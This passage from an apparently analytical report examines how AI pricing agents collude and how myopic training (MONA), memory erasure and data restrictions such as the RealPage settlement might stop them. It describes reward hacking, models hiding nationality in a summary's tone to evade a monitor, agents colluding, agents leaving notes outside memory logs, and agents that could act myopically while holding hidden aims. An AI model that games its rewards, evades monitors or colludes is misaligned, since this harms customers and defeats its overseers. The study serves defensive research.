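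Each training episode lasted 16 periods and the prompt displayed the period number, so a model could have learned to undercut in period 16. None did, and the pairs with high prices kept them until the audit sessions ended at period 100.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

The safety argument for short credit windows is mostly about single agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that when developers reward the wrong thing, an agent can learn an elaborate plan to exploit the mistake. Training that ignores everything beyond a limited time gives the agent no incentive to develop such a plan, even if nobody would have noticed the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind prefers this to making an agent optimise less hard in general, which would weaken all its planning and execution, but accepts that a simple version might produce agents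 that cannot plan ahead.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In one of their tasks, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the tests.
2. An overseer, which is another language model in this experiment, rates whether the tests are valid and correct. It does not see what happens later.
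3. Training credits the tests with that rating and nothing else.
4. The model writes the program, and training credits the program with the share of tests it passes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the first step, where the model writes them, so the model learns to write tests that are correct but trivially easy to pass. MONA removes this incentive by not passing the later reward back to the first step. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

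In general, MONA credits an action with its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes any incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by influencing the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising. MONA therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, which is cheating that needs several steps, and does not address cheating that works in one step.

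Another experiment, Camera Dropbox, gives the clearest numbers. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, which is meant to limit the agent to one point. But the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. Blocking the camera earns no reward itself, so an agent has to value later rewards to learn to do it.

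*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from the data that came with the original code. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The approval in this experiment was ideal because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already behaved correctly. When Heath used approval learned from examples, the best run showed no cheating but completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

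### What carries over to collusion

Not undercutting a rival is also a multi-step plan, in which an agent gives up profit now to avoid a price war later. If training credits each action only with its immediate reward, the agent has no reason to hold back, just as it has no reason to block a camera for a later reward. Tran and Yu tested this part of the method in runs with a δ of 0, but those runs did not include an overseer's approval.

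Adding the overseer's approval to the reward could bring collusion back. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward available under the best possible policy, one-step training produces a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. Suppose a pricing agent faces a rival that follows grim trigger, and the agent's overseer approves each price according to the future profit the overseer expects, with a discount factor of 0.95. Profit plus approval is then 6.75 for keeping to the monopoly price of 1.92 and 4.65 for undercutting, the same long-run values that a patient Q-learning agent would use. An agent trained one step at a time would keep to the monopoly price, because the approval restores the future profit that one-step training leaves out.

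An overseer could approve collusive pricing without meaning to collude. "Don't start a price war" is ordinary business advice, and the firm that employs the overseer benefits from following it. MONA restricts an agent to plans that its overseer understands and likes, which helps against strategies that nobody foresaw. But high prices sustained by fear of retaliation are easy to understand and attractive to the seller. The overseer would have to deliberately withhold approval from them, which would require some idea of the competitive price.

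Approval based on results is risky in other settings too. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and they penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this when the overseer judged only the summary. But when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model hid nationality in the summaries again, so the two steps worked together to evade the monitor even though training credited only one of them.

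Farquhar and colleagues tried once to test MONA with competing agents. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could outbid the other in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. Under MONA, where each bidder learned from one auction at a time, they expected both to bid up to their limits.

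The bidders trained with MONA competed, but the bidders trained in the ordinary way also ended up competing, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. The ordinarily trained bidders had earlier tried to collude, and some signalled how much they could pay by opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that problems with the training set-up kept these arrangements from lasting. The experiment is therefore inconclusive, and whether the full MONA method prevents collusion between separate agents remains untested.

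### Why short-sighted training may not produce short-sighted agents

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking. Training may encourage a model to consider only the present, but it does not guarantee that the model will.

A language model learns much of its behaviour from text, before any reinforcement learning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes evidence that facts in this text can shape what a model later does. In one example, training a model on documents about reward hacking led it to hack rewards. A model trained on text about price wars might likewise start reinforcement learning with a tendency to retaliate.

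GPT-5.2 appears to have such a habit. When Tran and Yu gave it the pricing prompt from Fish and colleagues' study, it matched a forced 10% cut in full, though they had not trained it in pricing. It did not match the cut when the prompt made only the current period count. Even so, prices reached the cartel level in only two of eight sessions.

Further training changes such a habit only if the model encounters situations where the habit matters. If prices quickly become competitive in training, the model may never see a cut from a high price, so its response to one remains unknown. Tran and Yu tested this response in their short-sighted model by holding both sellers at 2.00 for eight periods before forcing a cut. The model lowered its price by only 11% of the cut, less than the 37% that would have maximised current profit.

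The result was less reassuring for Llama-3.2-1B, trained against the cheater with a δ of 0. It settled near the competitive price, but after a forced price cut by its rival, it lowered its own price by 59% of the cut, when its best reply was 41%. Eight periods later its price was still lower by 74% of the cut. The pair had no high price to defend, so this was not collusion, but training with a one-period window had not produced a seller that simply maximised current profit.

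Apparent collusion can also persist under short-sighted training. Tran and Yu ran self-play in a second market, where two traders privately know what an asset is worth. Heavy trading moves the price against both of them, so a cartel would trade less. Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the asset value given in the prompt, at both settings of the discount factor δ. In one version of the market, this earned the traders about 1.15 times the competitive profit, roughly what a cartel would earn. But the model ordered the same amount when it was the only informed trader, so its restraint did not depend on having a rival.

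### When luck or selection restores the long view

Farquhar and colleagues show by example that a longer horizon can make an agent earn less long-run reward. In a three-step problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The first agent takes the path that starts with 1 and happens to reach the 100.

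A short-sighted agent can stumble into a harmful long-term plan in the same way, if the first step also earns immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning, since undesirable plans that look good are hard to find by accident. That seems less reassuring for pricing, because a high price is a simple action, and the Q-learning agents that Asker and colleagues trained with a δ of 0 often found it.

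Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested for this problem by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent with a δ of 0 should always defect, but in three of five runs a plain Q-learning agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeats its last action, so it tends to cooperate just after cooperating, which earns 0, and to defect just after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates therefore overstate the immediate reward from cooperating relative to defecting.

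Agents trained with a simpler policy-learning method almost always defected, as intended, until the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with a δ of 0, but those that cooperated with their future selves scored higher and survived, so cooperation became common in large populations.

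The same thing could happen at a firm that uses no special algorithm. Suppose it trains ten pricing models on short-term reward, tries each in a market for a month and keeps the most profitable. This selects for long-run profit, which the training left out, so models that happen to support high prices would have an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to move the agents between copies of the game so that one agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most of their tests, though it still reached 20% with small, frequently updated populations. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the worry was that the system would change its users' interests to make them easier to predict.

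### Agents that reason about their copies

An agent may have reasons to cooperate that do not involve the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But the agent may know that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too and it ends up with −9 points, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too and it ends up with 0.

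The argument applies directly to two sellers that run the same model. If each is certain that the other will choose the same price as it does, it expects to earn 0.337 by charging 1.92, the monopoly price, and 0.223 by charging 1.47. It therefore prefers the monopoly price even with a δ of 0 and only one round to play. This preference doesn't depend on a threat, so neither a shorter window nor less monitoring would remove it.

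An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent that exists after the thousandth step. An agent that maximizes only its own current reward will not press the button if it assigns more than a 10% probability to being one of those agents.

A commenter on the post argues that current training methods work against this kind of reasoning because they usually reward individual actions. An agent that defects against its copy therefore receives more credit than one that cooperates. The commenter expects collusion mainly where developers select whole policies, as in population-based training. Tran and Yu's self-play results fit this view, because the short-sighted copies learned to charge 1.47. But such a small model probably did not reason about being a copy, so the result is weak evidence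 about more capable ones.

The hardest case to rule out is a model that has longer-term aims but acts short-sightedly throughout training, a possibility raised in the post *Partial Agency*. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related objection from Richard Ngo, that a model with a settled character may pursue plans that its training never rewarded. Forced price cuts can reveal such a model only if it behaves in the audit as it would in the market. Another comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore argues that rewarding short-sighted behaviour is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will need training methods that act on how the model reaches its decisions.

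## Erasing memory and restricting data about rivals

An operator who cannot retrain an agent can still weaken enforcement by limiting what the agent remembers and what data it receives.

### Deleting part of the record or all of it

Cahyono tested memory limits on three current models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. As in Luo and colleagues' study, two agents come to accept each other's work although they cannot exchange the full evidence the rule requires. For each model, Cahyono saved the records of 15 pairs once they were colluding, then resumed each record many times with one change per run, for 1,325 runs in total.

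In one set of runs, Cahyono stopped the reward without telling the agents and deleted some or all of both agents' memories. The table shows how often both agents still accepted over the next five episodes.

| What both agents lost | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with each decision | 26% | 99% | 100% |
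| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Erasing the agents' entire memory ended collusion in all 45 pairs. Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases where only one part was deleted, though in two of those it fell to 45% or less. The agents seem to have stored the same habit in several parts of their memory. When GPT-6-Luna lost both its reflections and its reasons, joint acceptance dropped to 3%, far lower than after either deletion alone. Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept still did so in 96% of episodes after losing their chat, compared with 22% for pairs that had gradually started accepting without an open agreement. Cahyono suggests that the pairs with an open agreement had restated it elsewhere, for example in their reasons.

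A rolling memory also reduced collusion in a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs. When the agents could remember only their last two episodes, collusion ended as soon as the reward stopped. When they could remember five, it faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and with the full record it continued at 72% for ten episodes. DeepSeek kept colluding after every partial deletion, so a rolling memory of the same length might affect it less, but Cahyono did not test this.

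Full erasure worked this well only because the reward had stopped. When the reward continued, pairs with erased memories were colluding again within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. High prices remain profitable in a market, so these runs are the better guide to what erasure would do there.

### Replacing one agent

Operators might prefer to replace only one of the two agents. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recommend something similar in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, which looks for AI equivalents of the measures people use against cartels and corruption. They liken rotating officials to changing an agent's partners or model version, and they expect such changes to disrupt the stable conditions that collusion needs.

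Cahyono's results support this only when the reward has stopped. The newcomer then never accepted unverified work, so joint acceptance ended, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its decisions with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. While the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept it too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, far more often than when both agents started afresh. DeepSeek pairs colluded again every time, whether one or both agents started afresh.

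Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs in which a different model was brought in, and every combination of models colluded more often than two fresh agents did. By contrast, Q-learning agents' profits fall sharply when they meet a new partner. Cahyono's explanation is that a Q-learning agent fits its strategy to one rival, while the agents in these runs had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, whoever sends it.

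The task involves no punishment, so the experiment shows how a shared habit persists, not how enforcement does. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require erasing memory. After telling colluding agents that they could now send complete evidence, Cahyono planted faulty work, which the agents accepted in only 2 of 135 cases. An unexplained fine for each improper acceptance had no significant effect.

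### Erasing memory in a market

Suppose that an operator erases both sellers' records at random moments in the standard market, and that the sellers always start again at the monopoly price. A seller that has cheated then escapes the rest of its punishment at the next erasure. If w is the chance of an erasure between one period and the next, grim trigger deters cheating as long as

δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.39.

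At a δ of 0.95, the operator would have to erase the records about 59% of the time to rule out the monopoly price. Rarer erasures could still help if fresh agents need many rounds to find a high price. An erasure the agents know about in advance should work better than a random one, because it acts like an announced last round.

All of this assumes the sellers cannot look up what they have forgotten. Cahyono ran a pilot auction in which five buyers and five sellers, all GPT-6-Luna agents, could see a public record of past trades. Sellers with erased memories read the record and asked the same price as before for all ten remaining rounds. An operator would also have to restrict access to public price histories.

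Fresh agents may also not start at competitive prices. In another pilot, Cahyono used the standard market's demand and found three pairs of sellers whose prices had settled in a band around the monopoly price. When both sellers kept their memories, they stayed in the band in all 30 of the periods that followed. When Cahyono replaced both with fresh agents, they were in the band for only one period of 30, because they opened at even higher prices. Cahyono concluded that neither pilot could separate lasting collusion from inertia, but the second suggests that an operator who erases agents' memories could raise prices.

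### The age limit in the RealPage settlement

The best-known legal limit on data about rivals comes from the US rental market. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 over its use of competing landlords' confidential data, and the two sides agreed on settlement terms in November 2025. Eight public comments did not change the department's view that the terms were adequate (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

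The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats data differently depending on when the software uses them:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not draw on non-public data that RealPage holds about other owners' properties, apart from narrow exceptions.
- When RealPage trains its models, it may use such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force.
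- Public data, including advertised rents and discounts, remain available throughout.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) bases the age limit on the length of leases. The most common lease is 12 months, and only about 7% run longer. RealPage may treat lease data as inactive without checking once they are 16 months old. Even with old data, the settlement lets RealPage train only one model on other landlords' rents, which is the model that predicts whether tenants will renew. None of RealPage's models may distinguish areas smaller than a state.

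One exception covers buildings with less than two years of their own data. If the owner has no comparable building, the software may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of market surveys from before October 2024.

### Would a 12-month delay stop collusion?

Suppose sellers learned of each other's price cuts only after 12 months. By the delay formula for the standard market, a seller would undercut the monopoly price only if it valued a profit one year away at less than 39% of the same profit today. Almost no firm discounts the future that heavily, so a 12-month delay would not stop firms that plan for the long run from colluding.

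A 12-month delay on data about rivals could stop agents with a shorter horizon from holding the monopoly price. At a δ of 0.95 per price change, the delay must last 19 periods, so 12 months is long enough if the agents reprice at least every 19 days or so. Agents that reprice monthly could still hold the monopoly price. The delay is therefore more effective when the operator also shortens the agents' horizon.

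The settlement is stricter than this test on confidential data, because it bans the software from using most of it at all when recommending a rent. Year-old data can shape what a model has learned about tenants, but they don't reveal a new price cut. The settlement is much looser on advertised rents. Rivals can see a cut in an advertised rent at once, so the delay is close to zero and the critical discount factor is still 0.39.

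The settlement mainly hides the rent that tenants actually pay after private discounts. This makes it safer for a landlord to undercut its rivals in secret, which should help competition. But the settlement's definition of public data includes any asking price or discount that a landlord quotes to someone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter, so a rival could learn of some discounts by sending someone to ask.

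The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for competition, points out two further gaps. A landlord can still enter what it knows about competitors into the software, which can use that information to recommend the landlord's own rents. The judgment stops RealPage from passing this information to other landlords or training its models on it, although the institute's comments say that training is allowed. In a town with a few large landlords, each could collect the others' figures and enter them separately.

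The other gap is that software can raise prices without any monitoring or confidential data, by giving everyone the same advice. If RealPage told every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20%, each could safely raise them by 10%, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice. Limits on data cannot prevent this. The settlement does stop RealPage from rewarding landlords who accept its recommendations or making them hard to reject.

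Some state laws go further than the settlement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that several firms use and that draw on competitors' data, public or not. It bars firms from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. A New York law of October 2025 applies to rental software that collects prices from several landlords and recommends rents. It covers historical as well as current prices and has no 12-month exemption.

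Another federal settlement is stricter, but only about a company's own software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers it sued alongside RealPage, would stop the company from training its own software on outsiders' confidential data of any age. Willow Bridge could still license software that meets the RealPage terms, and so benefit from models trained on year-old data.

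A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Several states are still pursuing their own claims. They reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement has made those claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

### Working out a hidden price from one's own sales

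Even if an operator hid every rival's price, a seller in the standard market that knows the demand formula could calculate its rival's price exactly from its own price p₁ and its own sales q₁:

p₂ = 2 − 0.25 × ln(a/q₁ − a − 1), where a = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25).

At a price of 1.92, a is 1.38. If the seller's sales drop from 0.37 to 0.22 per potential customer, the formula gives a rival price of 1.66.

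Real sales also vary by chance, but in a large market this variation does little to hide a rival's price. With 1,000 potential customers choosing independently, the seller expects 367 sales if its rival charges 1.92 and 220 if the rival charges 1.66. Chance typically moves the total by only about 15.

A small seller has more trouble detecting a price cut. With 20 potential customers, it expects about seven sales if its rival has not cut its price and four if it has. Suppose the seller treats four sales or fewer as a sign of cheating. Sales are that low in about 9% of periods without a price cut and 54% of periods with one, so a cut makes low sales about six times as likely. When sellers share a public signal, the monopoly price is worth defending if a cut makes the sign of cheating at least 65% more likely. Here each seller sees only its own sales, which makes it harder to coordinate a punishment,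 but the information is good enough.

Swings in total demand would make the signal even less reliable. Even so, Calzolari and colleagues' Q-learning agents colluded when they saw only a price that depended partly on random demand. Language models may not make the inference at all. The DeepSeek agent that could not see its rival's prices, for example, kept its own price too high. An operator shouldn't rely on that failure, because a more capable agent could estimate demand from its own records. RealPage's software already does something similar with a model that predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a given apartment, and the settlement lets the software keep using each building's own data. If applications fall well short of the prediction, a rival may have offered a discount.

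### What happened when prices became public

Restricting data would help most where sellers cannot already see each other's real prices. This was true of Danish ready-mix concrete, where buyers negotiated discounts privately. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual firms' actual prices for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices of these grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They considered a business upturn and a capacity shortage as explanations, and concluded that publication had probably helped the firms compete less hard. The evidence covers one industry over a short period, but it fits the theory well because publication exposed secret discounts.

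Publishing retail prices also lets customers find the cheapest seller. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, studied a Chilean website that showed the prices of individual petrol stations. The government introduced it region by region, so Luco could compare stations that had to publish their prices with stations that did not yet have to. Margins rose 9% on average, but rose least where drivers searched most for low prices.

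Evidence from Germany is mixed. Since 2013, petrol stations there have had to report each price change almost immediately to a government database, which supplies price-comparison apps. *The Impact of the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels on Gasoline Prices in Germany* (Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth, 2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that prices rose. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter) compared German stations with French ones and found that margins fell. Margins could plausibly fall if the stations already watched each other closely, because drivers would then learn more from the database than sellers would.

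Hiding retail prices from everyone could therefore backfire, because customers would find it harder to switch from an expensive seller to a cheaper one. Ideally, only customers would see current prices, but a pricing agent that can browse the web can read the same pages they do.

Restricting information that customers cannot use is safer. Idowu and colleagues describe how container shipping companies publicly announced price increases that they were not bound to carry out, until the European Commission made them stop in 2016 without fining them. Rivals can learn from such announcements what a firm hopes to charge, but customers cannot rely on them to get a particular price.

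Idowu and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI agents, such as delayed or combined reports on competitors, restricted access to past conversations, and changing pseudonyms. They also suggest penalizing an agent that has colluded by shortening its planning horizon or cutting off shared memory. Most of these proposals have not been tested experimentally. Combining reports could have the opposite of the intended effect, because in the theory of noisy monitoring, merging several noisy reports into one can make collusion easier. Changing pseudonyms would make it harder to punish the right agent in a large market, but with only two sellers each would still know who its rival was.

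### Who could check

Under the RealPage settlement, a monitor checks whether the company follows the limits on its use of data. The Justice Department chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays. The monitor can inspect the program code, interview staff, and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and sets prices. RealPage's officers must also certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The monitor serves for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts for up to seven years, and the department can still inspect the code after the monitor leaves.

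With this access, an inspector can trace which data RealPage feeds into its software. It is much harder to find out how a landlord learned the figures it typed in. Inferences a seller draws from its own sales are harder still to police, because the seller uses only data it may lawfully hold. For this reason, the American Antitrust Institute wants the department to keep watching rents as well, and to reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. That test is hard to apply because nobody can calculate a competitive rent as exactly as the competitive price in the standard market.

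Memory limits would need a different kind of inspection. Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms log each time an agent reads or writes shared or lasting memory. The platform that hosts the agents is best placed to keep this log, because the firm that owns them profits from high prices and has little reason to erase their memory. A marketplace that supplies only price data can verify what it sends, but not what the agents store or find elsewhere.

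A log may also miss copies of an agent's memory. Like the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, a pricing agent could leave a note somewhere the log does not cover. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers can easily copy, restart or slightly alter an agent to escape a penalty. A firm could evade a memory limit the same way, by erasing one copy's memory in front of an inspector and running another copy that still has its record.

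An inspector could instead test behaviour by comparing an agent whose memory has been erased with a newly started one in the same simulated situation. This worked in Cahyono's approval task, where erased agents returned to rejecting unverified work, just like agents that had never received a reward. In a pricing market, a match would show only that the erasure was complete, because a habit the model acquired in training would survive in both agents, and both might charge high prices from the start.

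## What short horizons and limited observation cost

Suppose an agent can spend 1 now to earn an extra 0.2 in each of the next ten periods. At a δ of 0.95, the ten payments are worth 1.52 today, so the agent invests. At any δ below about 0.87, they are worth less than 1, so it refuses. But grim trigger can hold the monopoly price in the standard market at any δ above 0.39. An agent with a δ between 0.39 and 0.87 would therefore turn down a good investment but could still collude.

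At a δ of 0.39, the ten payments are worth only 0.13. Even an investment that paid out forever would have to return about 1.5 per period for each 1 spent. Q-learning agents often stop colluding at a higher δ than theory predicts, but the investment would still not be worth making. In one of Kasberger and colleagues' games, the agents almost never cooperated at a δ of 0.75, where the ten payments are worth 0.57.

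A firm can avoid part of this cost by limiting only its pricing agent and leaving investments to people or other software. But some pricing decisions are also investments. Suppose a price test costs 0.05 in lost profit and reveals a price that earns 0.01 more in every later period. The test is worth running only if δ is at least 0.83, and an agent with a δ of 0 would never run it on purpose.

### An upper limit on the loss

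Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, and Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a limit on how much a short horizon can cost. Suppose a firm discounts the future by δ but its agent plans with a lower discount factor, δ′. If the agent understands its environment perfectly and earns between 0 and R in each period, its plan loses the firm at most

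R × [1/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ′)].

A reward t periods away has a weight of δ^t for the firm and δ′^t for the agent, so the agent undervalues it by at most R(δ^t − δ′^t). Over all periods, this adds up to at most R times the difference between the two effective horizons. The firm can earn at most R/(1 − δ) in total. As a share of that maximum, the firm's loss is at most 1 minus the ratio of the agent's horizon to the firm's. Halving the horizon can reduce the firm's earnings by up to half of the maximum, and cutting δ from 0.95 to 0.39 can reduce them by up to 92% of it.

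Losses can reach that limit. Suppose an agent must choose between earning 0.64 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 in every later period. With a δ of 0.39, it takes the 0.64 because it values the later payments at slightly less. A firm with a δ of 0.95 values those payments at 19, so it loses 18.36 from the agent's choice.

In ordinary tasks the limit is usually too loose to help. Suppose a seller with a δ of 0.95 earns 1 per period and gets the investment opportunity once. Refusing it costs the seller 0.52 out of a possible 20.52, or 2.6%. Under the formula, the loss could be as high as 22, which is more than the seller could have earned in total. To guarantee a loss below 10% of the maximum, the agent's effective horizon would have to be at least 18 periods instead of 20, and an agent that patient can easily collude.

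The actual loss depends on how much today's choices affect tomorrow's opportunities. If they have no effect, an agent with a δ of 0 loses nothing. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for such properties that give tighter limits on the loss when the agent's model is accurate. Many tasks also have a point beyond which looking further ahead doesn't help. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), the profit of a battery operator with perfect information rises as it looks further ahead, then levels off.

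Cutting the horizon below that point can make an agent less safe as well as less profitable. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a learning agent in a simulated control task. Whenever the agent was about to act dangerously, a safety shield used a planner to choose a safe action instead. The agent earned much more reward and triggered the shield less often when the planner looked five steps ahead rather than one. Looking nine steps ahead ended up no better than looking five. The one-step planner did worse even though it also used an estimate of the long-run value of where its plan would lead.

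Some of what a firm loses is collusive profit, which the operator wanted to remove. In the standard market, a short-sighted seller facing grim trigger earns 4.65 in discounted profit instead of 6.75. Collusion would have taken that extra profit from customers, so the 31% loss shouldn't count as a loss of capability.

### When a shorter horizon helps

The limit assumes that the agent understands its environment perfectly. If the agent has to learn from limited data, planning less far ahead can improve its results.

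Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that could turn out to be best, where a policy assigns an action to every situation. When δ′ is 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward can be best. As δ′ rises, more policies become candidates. With ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be best when δ′ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, errors in the data are more likely to make a bad policy look best, just as a flexible statistical model can fit noise.

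They add a second term to the limit for this risk:

[2R/(1 − δ′)²] × √[ln(2SAN/ε) ÷ 2n].

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, N the number of candidate policies, n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation, and ε the chance that the limit fails. A longer horizon shrinks the first term and raises the second. The best δ′ is therefore an intermediate value, which rises as the agent collects more data.

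This combined limit is even looser than the first. For a task with ten situations, two actions and a true δ of 0.99, 50,000 observations of every action in every situation would guarantee only that the loss is below about 89% of the maximum, with 95% confidence. The limit explains why a shorter horizon can help, but it is too loose to use for choosing one.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows the effect with far less data. They generated 1,000 random decision problems of this size, again with a true δ of 0.99. For each problem, they gave the agent records of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. The agent estimated how the problem worked, found the best plan for its estimate at each of 11 values of δ′, and used each plan in the real problem. Losses were highest when δ′ was very low or very high. The best δ′ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even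 with 50 runs. Choosing δ′ by testing plans on held-out data came close to the best results.

Approximate calculations can have the same effect as scarce data. Petrik and Scherrer trained a program to play Tetris, where a line is worth the same whenever the player clears it, so the true δ is 1. The program cleared about 4,000 lines per game with a δ′ of 1 and just over 20,000 with a δ′ between 0.84 and 0.88. They suggest the lower δ′ helped because a player clears a line only once every 2.5 pieces on average, while errors in the program's estimates arise at every step. Lowering δ′ therefore removes more error than useful information.

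The gains from a short horizon should shrink as agents improve. *POMRL* (2022) finds that both more data and better prior knowledge lengthen the best planning horizon. A language model brings a lot of prior knowledge to a task, so a short horizon is more likely to hurt its performance than to protect it from its own errors.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) find in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may help especially when an agent sees only part of its situation. But an agent that could gather the missing information needs patience to do so. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward. At a δ of 0.99, the agent that values information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of finding the best-paying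 option. At 0.9 and 0.95, the advantage disappeared and both agents made equally few observations.

### What trained and prompted agents lose

MONA trains an agent one step at a time and adds an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment directly measures the trade-off between safety and reward under this method. A model that ignores nationality can decide at most 70% of the cases correctly, so its average score can't exceed 0.4, with 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. They report that MONA reached roughly this score, while ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it by secretly using nationality. In this task, the only measured loss from using MONA was reward that the developers did not want the model to earn.

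Short horizons hurt performance more when nobody supplies the foresight the agent lacks. In Camera Dropbox, pushing a box to the hole takes several steps that earn no reward, so an agent trained one step at a time without approval failed to do the task. Performance improved with longer horizons, but eventually the agent learned to block the camera. Some horizons were long enough for the agent to learn the task but too short for it to learn to cheat, and this safe range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes.

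In pricing, a rolling planning window of two periods is enough to sustain the monopoly price against an opponent playing grim trigger, so any window long enough for useful planning is also long enough for collusion.

Approval cannot restore everything either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, an agent trained with MONA does at least as well as that expert. But the agent is unlikely to find plans whose value the overseer can't see. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA yet, because the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify its drawbacks. They gave that advice before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

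When language-model agents are only instructed to be short-sighted, how much they lose depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted DeepSeek pairs settled at the competitive price, so they lost only their collusive profit. The GPT-5-mini pairs cut their prices to about 1.05, where each seller earns about 0.02 per round, a tenth of the competitive profit. The instruction had made them worse at maximising current profit, which was still their task.

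Erasing an agent's memory also removes the records it needs to learn about demand. When DeepSeek was the only seller in a market, it charged between 1.33 and 1.50 at first, then tried prices as high as 5.00, and settled at 1.82 after about 220 rounds. It earned 20–44% less per round at its early prices than at its final one. If an operator erased its records every 100 rounds, the agent might never get past this early stage.

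### Losing cooperation that people want

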